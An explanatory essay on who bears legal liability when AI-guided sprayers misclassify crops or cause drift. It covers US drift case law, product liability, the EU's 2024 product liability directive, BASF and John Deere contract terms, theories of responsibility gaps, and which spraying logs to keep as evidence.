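Suppose software mistakes a beet plant for a weed and sprays it with a product whose label allows spot treatment in beet. The plant dies, but the regulator probably has no case. If the machine sprays in a 12 mph wind when the label's limit is 10, the applicator has broken the law even if no crop is damaged. US federal law allows civil fines without proof that the applicator knew about the violation, although a farmer spraying their own land normally gets a warning first. Criminal penalties require a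 knowing violation. AI Standard of Care, an unsigned website on AI liability, lists both civil fines and criminal penalties among the risks for farmers who follow software's advice in good faith.

There is no well-known court decision on AI-guided spraying, though trial courts may have heard such disputes and suppliers may have settled others privately. Predictions about how a court would rule therefore have to start from older cases about crop dusters, hired sprayers and autopilots.

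### Claims over drift

A neighbour whose crop suffers from drift can bring several kinds of claim. Negligence requires proof that the person spraying took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the loss. Failure to follow the product label is useful evidence. Trespass requires a physical entry onto the neighbour's land, and courts disagree about whether droplets count. Minnesota's Supreme Court decided in *Johnson v. Paynesville Farmers Union* (2012) that they do not. Nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the use of land, but many states restrict nuisance claims against farms. Under strict liability, the neighbour does not have to prove carelessness.

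The 1957 Louisiana case *Gotreaux v. Gary* shows how much strict liability can matter. A tenant rice farmer hired a contractor to spray the herbicide 2,4-D from the air, and it destroyed a neighbour's cotton. Lashmet and Zetzsche report in *50-State Survey* that the court held the farmer liable without requiring proof of negligence, even if the spraying had followed modern and accepted methods. By contrast, in the Arkansas case *Mangrum v. Pigue* (2004), Roundup sprayed from the air affected a neighbour's corn, but the neighbour lost for lack of evidence that anyone had applied it carelessly. Since 1996, Louisiana's civil code has limited no-fault liability between neighbours to pile driving and blasting, so a claim like *Gotreaux* would probably need proof of fault there today.

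Lashmet and Zetzsche found that 27 US jurisdictions had addressed strict liability for pesticide drift, and 19 of them had rejected it for aerial spraying. So in most places, the operator of an automated sprayer pays for drift only if the neighbour proves carelessness, which could mean ignoring a wind alarm or running more machines than one supervisor can handle.

A landowner who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence, but courts make an exception for inherently dangerous work. Of the 20 jurisdictions that had considered aerial spraying, 16 applied this exception. In *Boroughs v. Joiner* (1976), Alabama's Supreme Court held that a landowner could not avoid liability by hiring someone else to spray from the air, but declined to impose strict liability. A neighbour in Alabama must therefore prove that the contractor was careless, and can then collect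 from the landowner as well.

Courts in some states treat ground spraying more leniently than aerial spraying. A federal court applying Kansas law found that spraying herbicide from the ground in farming country was not inherently dangerous. A farmer who hires a drone contractor may therefore face a risk that a farmer who hires a ground robot does not.

It is unclear whether courts would treat a drone flying a few metres above the crop the same way as a crop duster. Arkansas courts stopped treating crop dusting as inherently dangerous partly because aviation had become commonplace. A Georgia court in 2011 focused instead on how likely the poison was to spread to nearby land. By that reasoning, a drone whose spray drifts less than a plane's might count as less dangerous.

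### Faulty software and bad advice

An injured person can also claim against the manufacturer. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A camera fitted at the wrong angle in the factory is a manufacturing defect. A person detector that cannot recognise someone crouching may have a design defect if a safer design was practical. A menu that does not show the driver how many small weeds the lowest sensitivity setting misses could support a claim about warnings.

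Classification errors are harder to fit into these categories, because a classifier can work as designed and still make mistakes. If the manufacturer states that 3% of crop plants will be sprayed by mistake, one dead plant proves very little. It would be much more persuasive to show that the manufacturer knew the error rate was far higher in one crop variety and kept selling the software for it.

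Liability also depends on the type of loss. Many US courts leave purely financial losses from a faulty product to contract law, and allow a product liability claim only if the product injures someone or damages property other than itself. A crop killed by the spray might count as other property. If the machine misses weeds and the yield falls, the loss looks more like the result of a machine failing to do its job, which is usually a matter for the contract.

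It is hard to predict whether automation will make manufacturers pay more often, but Janzen, an American agricultural lawyer, expects it to. He argues that John Deere is not liable when a tractor driver falls asleep and runs into an intersection, but would be if faulty software failed to stop the tractor. He also expects manufacturers to blame farmers for poor calibration, and farmers to blame the design.

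*Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) reports that courts have generally held airlines, rather than manufacturers, liable for accidents involving aircraft autopilots. Manufacturers wrote careful disclaimers and rarely settled claims. They can now also argue that an autopilot that meets federal requirements is unlikely to pose a reasonably foreseeable risk, and that pilots have a duty to monitor it and take over.

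No US regulator approves weed classifiers, so a sprayer's manufacturer cannot cite official approval in its defense. It can still argue that the driver should have been watching. That argument is reasonable for a blocked nozzle but weak for a single misclassified plant, which no driver could have noticed in time.

Advisers also owe farmers reasonable care, and courts usually compare an adviser with other competent advisers. A column in Precision Farming Dealer applies this test to software that recommends when to spray dicamba. If other crop advisers would have recommended waiting, a jury could find the software's provider negligent. The farmer who followed the recommendation might be negligent too, so a neighbour could sue both.

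This comparison is hard to apply if the software makes fewer mistakes than human advisers but occasionally makes one that no human would. It is easier to apply to an adviser who approves a draft written by software. Blaming the software is a poor defence if a competent reader would have caught the wrong dose, but a better one if the photograph could not have shown the disease.

### Europe's new product liability directive

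The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the sprayer or in the cloud, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An advice app would therefore fall under the directive. Information alone is not a product, so an e-book that lists the wrong dose would not be covered. The text of a chatbot's answer is harder to classify because it is information produced by software.

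The directive allows only natural persons to claim, and it does not cover property that they use exclusively for professional purposes. A dead commercial crop therefore appears to fall outside it, whether the crop belongs to the farmer or a neighbour. A neighbour could claim for a child's chemical burn or damage to a family vegetable garden. An injured farm worker could also claim, because the professional exclusion applies only to property.

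The directive makes these claims easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Where necessary, the court can require that evidence in an understandable form and protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

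Manufacturers normally escape liability for a defect that probably arose after sale. They lose this defence if they control the software, update or missing safety update that caused the defect. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid a claim by showing that its person detector worked well before an update it controlled.

The directive also prevents a manufacturer from limiting what it owes an injured person through contract terms or by blaming a third party. If a defect in the person detector and a farmer's wrong setting together injure a bystander, the manufacturer still owes full compensation, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the farmer. The manufacturer may owe less if the injured person was careless.

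The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so a sprayer sold in 2025 stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. Member states also have to pass their own laws. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, while ten others had published drafts.

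The Commission proposed a second law to help with AI claims that depend on fault, but withdrew it in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). A commercial grower with a dead crop must therefore rely on the contract and national law. Britain may follow the EU on software. *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on bringing software and AI under strict product liability, but this is only a proposal.

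### What the suppliers' terms say

Two published contracts for American users divide the risk differently. BASF's *Field Manager Terms of Use* cover xarvio Field Manager, an app that recommends when to spray and makes maps for varying the dose across a field. John Deere's *See & Spray 2024 License Agreement* (2023) covers the software that determines where the nozzles spray.

| | BASF, xarvio app | John Deere, See & Spray licence |
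|---|---|---|
| Promise of quality | None, and the user relies on the app at their own risk | No implied warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose |
| Most the supplier will pay the user | $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater | No overall sum stated |
| Liability it expressly keeps | None listed for bad advice | Statutory product liability, injury from its negligence, fraud, gross negligence and intentional acts |
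| Indemnity from the user | Claims arising from the user's content or use of the app | None in the licence itself, which also incorporates other Deere terms |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose the app recommends spraying on an unsuitable day, a neighbour wins $60,000, and the court divides it equally, so the farmer and BASF each owe $30,000. If the indemnity is enforceable, the farmer must also reimburse BASF for its $30,000 and its reasonable legal costs. If the farmer paid $2,000 for the app that year, they can recover at most $2,000 from BASF.

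A court might not enforce all of these contract terms. Many American courts require clear wording before they make a customer pay for a supplier's own negligence, and BASF's indemnity does not mention negligence. Neither contract prevents a neighbour from suing the supplier, because the neighbour is not a party to either.

Farmers follow the app's recommendations at their own risk, and BASF also excludes liability for losses that arise because they did not follow them. The terms recommend that users check all information from the app before using it, which makes the farmer the final reviewer. Users are also responsible for using any recommended product lawfully. BASF's *FIELD MANAGER APP*, a separate set of terms under German law, restricts the app to business users, so consumer protection law will generally not help them.

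John Deere (2025) advertises a savings guarantee for See & Spray. Customers pay $5 per unsprayed in-crop acre or $1 per unsprayed fallow acre, and nothing if the system does not save them money. The guarantee doesn't compensate anyone for dead crops or surviving weeds, and missed weeds can count as savings.

### Who deserves the blame?

A court can decide who pays for harm without deciding who is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee, but a machine that changes its own rules while it works can be beyond the control of both its manufacturer and its user. When such a machine causes harm, he concluded, nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed.

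The argument applies to few current sprayers, because their developers usually train a classifier, freeze it and release updates. People can also be responsible for an error rate without being able to predict each error. Nobody could have predicted which beet plants Ruigrok and colleagues' robot would wrongly spray, but a farmer who knew it would hit about 3% of them and still used it would have accepted that loss. A responsibility gap is more plausible in an unusual field where nobody knows the error rate, although somebody still chose to spray there without testing a strip first.

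In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the system's reputation. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A driver would be in this position if an employer blamed them for crop damage that no one in the cab could have seen.

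People can also use the idea to excuse real carelessness. A driver who selects the wrong crop and skips the test strip is not a scapegoat. To tell a careless driver from a scapegoat, an investigator has to ask what the driver knew, how much time they had and what they could have changed.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. A farmer has reason to keep spray off a neighbour's vines, so a robot that continues spraying after the wind turns towards them fails this condition. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. A sprayer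 could meet both conditions without anyone approving the spraying of each plant.

Both conditions are hard to measure, and the relevant reasons can conflict, since the farmer may want every weed dead while the neighbour wants no drift. A company could appear to meet the tracing condition by training one supervisor and naming them in the manual. If that supervisor had no real power to reduce the number of machines or stop a job, the company would have created the scapegoat that Elish describes.

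Guerra and colleagues ask which liability rule would give people the best incentives, and they propose combining negligence with strict liability for manufacturers. In their companion paper, operators and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for the rest. Farmers would still have a reason to test the sprayer, and manufacturers would have a reason to reduce errors that careful farmers cannot prevent. The rule would also cover what the researchers call design limitations, such as a situation the designers did not foresee, which ordinary product liability law might not treat as a defect.

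For spraying, this rule could encourage the manufacturer to leave too many weeds, because a dead crop plant is easy to find and claim for, while a missed weed may do most of its damage years later. With the earlier costs of 1 for a needless spray and 9 for a miss, the best threshold was 0.1. If the manufacturer has to pay the full cost of needless sprays but only a third of the cost of misses, its cheapest threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. A plant with a 0.2 probability of being a weed would go unsprayed, which saves the manufacturer money but costs the farmer more. Letting farmers choose the setting would avoid this, but the manufacturer could argue that the farmer had chosen carelessly.

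### One dead crop, four designs

Suppose a sprayer's classifier mistakes young sugar beet with red stems for weeds, and the farmer loses two hectares of beet. The herbicide's label allows it as a spot treatment, but it kills any beet it touches. American law applies, and the supplier's contract contains the usual disclaimers.

| Design | Who could have prevented it | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
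| An adviser approved the spray map | The adviser, or the manager who set the workload | The adviser's firm if the review was careless, otherwise the farmer |
| A driver set the sensitivity | Whoever could have tested a strip, or the manufacturer through a clearer display | The contractor if its driver was careless, or the farmer if driving |
| A remote supervisor watched ten machines | The company that chose ten, or the manufacturer through an alarm | The company if it sprays for hire, or the farmer if it is the farmer's own |
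| Nobody watched | The farmer, or the manufacturer that sold it for unattended work | The farmer, unless a claim against the manufacturer succeeds |

The adviser had the best chance to see the mistake before it did harm. Beet grows in straight rows, so a picture that included the surrounding ground should have made the error obvious. If the adviser's manager allowed one hour to review 1,500 patches, the manager could have prevented the loss more easily than the adviser. Their firm would probably pay in either case, but the adviser would be more likely to take the blame. If the screen showed only close-ups of single plants, the software company was also partly responsible, but its contract might leave the farmer or the adviser's firm to pay its share of the loss.

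The driver could not approve individual shots, but a test strip would have shown spray landing on the beet. If the farmer was driving, he or she would usually bear the loss because there is no contractor to claim from. But if the display does not show the threshold behind each setting, as on See & Spray, the farmer could pay for a choice whose risks the manufacturer understood much better.

The remote supervisor may have been unable to see the mistake, though at first they seem more at fault than the driver. If they check each of the ten machines for one minute in turn, each runs unseen for nine minutes between checks. A robot that treats two hectares an hour would take an hour to destroy the beet, so the supervisor would have looked at it about six times. If the screen showed only position, speed and flow rate, all six checks could have looked normal. The company could have given the supervisor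 fewer machines and more cameras, or required an alarm for unusually heavy spraying. Employers usually pay for their employees' negligence at work, so the supervisor probably wouldn't pay compensation but might lose their job. That would be a clear example of Elish's crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

When nobody is watching, the manufacturer can't argue that a supervisor should have intervened. That strengthens a claim about the design, especially if the manufacturer advertised unattended spraying but provided no alarm for abnormal spray rates. The claim is weaker if the farmer skipped a recommended test or switched off an alarm. Even a careful farmer might recover little under the contract, although the manufacturer had more control over the classifier. Guerra and colleagues' rule would make the manufacturer pay that farmer's loss.

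If the sprayer had crossed the boundary and killed a neighbour's beet instead, the neighbour could claim against both the operator and the manufacturer in any of the four designs. The supplier's contract would affect only how those two split the damages.

### The records that could settle the dispute

A plant's weed score can show whether the driver's choice of sensitivity made any difference. Suppose the log lists a score of 0.55 for most of the dead beet. Under See & Spray's published thresholds, the machine would spray those plants at the highest sensitivity (threshold 0.4) but not at medium (0.7). If the scores were 0.95, it would spray them even at the lowest sensitivity (0.9), so a different setting would not have saved the crop.

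An investigator can check this by running the saved images through the classifier again, but only with the software version that was in use during the spraying. An updated classifier could recognise the beet correctly and so hide the original mistake.

| Record | What it can show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and update dates | Whether an update introduced the error | The supplier and the machine |
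| Settings and the time of each change | Whether someone chose a risky setting | The farm's or contractor's account |
| Images | Whether a person could have recognised the crop | The machine or supplier, if anyone saved them |
| Scores | Whether another setting would have spared the crop | The machine or supplier, if the software logged them |
| Approvals, alerts and overrides | Who knew about a problem, and when | The farm's, contractor's or adviser's account |
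| Weather | Whether drift or a broken label condition contributed | The machine, the farm or a nearby weather station |

Scores take up much less space than images. At 360 decisions a second, a sprayer would produce about 10 million scores in eight hours, or roughly 200 megabytes at 20 bytes per score. At AutoWeed's rate of 46 images a second, eight hours of images would take up about 265 gigabytes if each were 200 kilobytes. A practical compromise is to keep every score, all the images around alerts and overrides, and a random sample of images from the rest of the field, including unsprayed ground.

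Access to these records depends partly on whose account they are in. John Deere's *Data Services & Subscriptions Statement* lists the inputs applied and historical reports among the data customers can see in its online Operations Center. The company promises in *Your Farm. Your Data. Your Call* that farm data belongs to the farmer, who decides which third parties receive it. But owning the data is little help if the machine deleted the images after each pass.

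John Deere's *MJD Terms and Conditions R4* gives employers control over information that results from an employee's activity in the employer's organisation account. If an employer blames a hired driver for choosing the wrong setting, the driver may therefore need the employer's permission to see the log that could clear them.

The farmer should copy the available records as soon as damage appears, and ask the supplier in writing to preserve the rest. The 2024 See & Spray licence requires machines in use to connect to the Operations Center at least once every three days, so recent records may still be only on the machine. The farmer should also not install an update until someone has saved the old version number and settings.

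It is better for the farmer and supplier to agree on access to the sprayer's logs before anything goes wrong. The EU directive's disclosure rules apply only to claims under the directive, so a commercial grower with a dead crop probably can't use them. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which advises life science companies, recommends establishing who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to fix it. A contract for a sprayer could name those people, give the farmer access to the logs and state how long the supplier must keep them. Keeping them for three years would match the directive's basic time limit for bringing a claim, but that period starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Keeping them for ten years would cover the final deadline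 for most claims.
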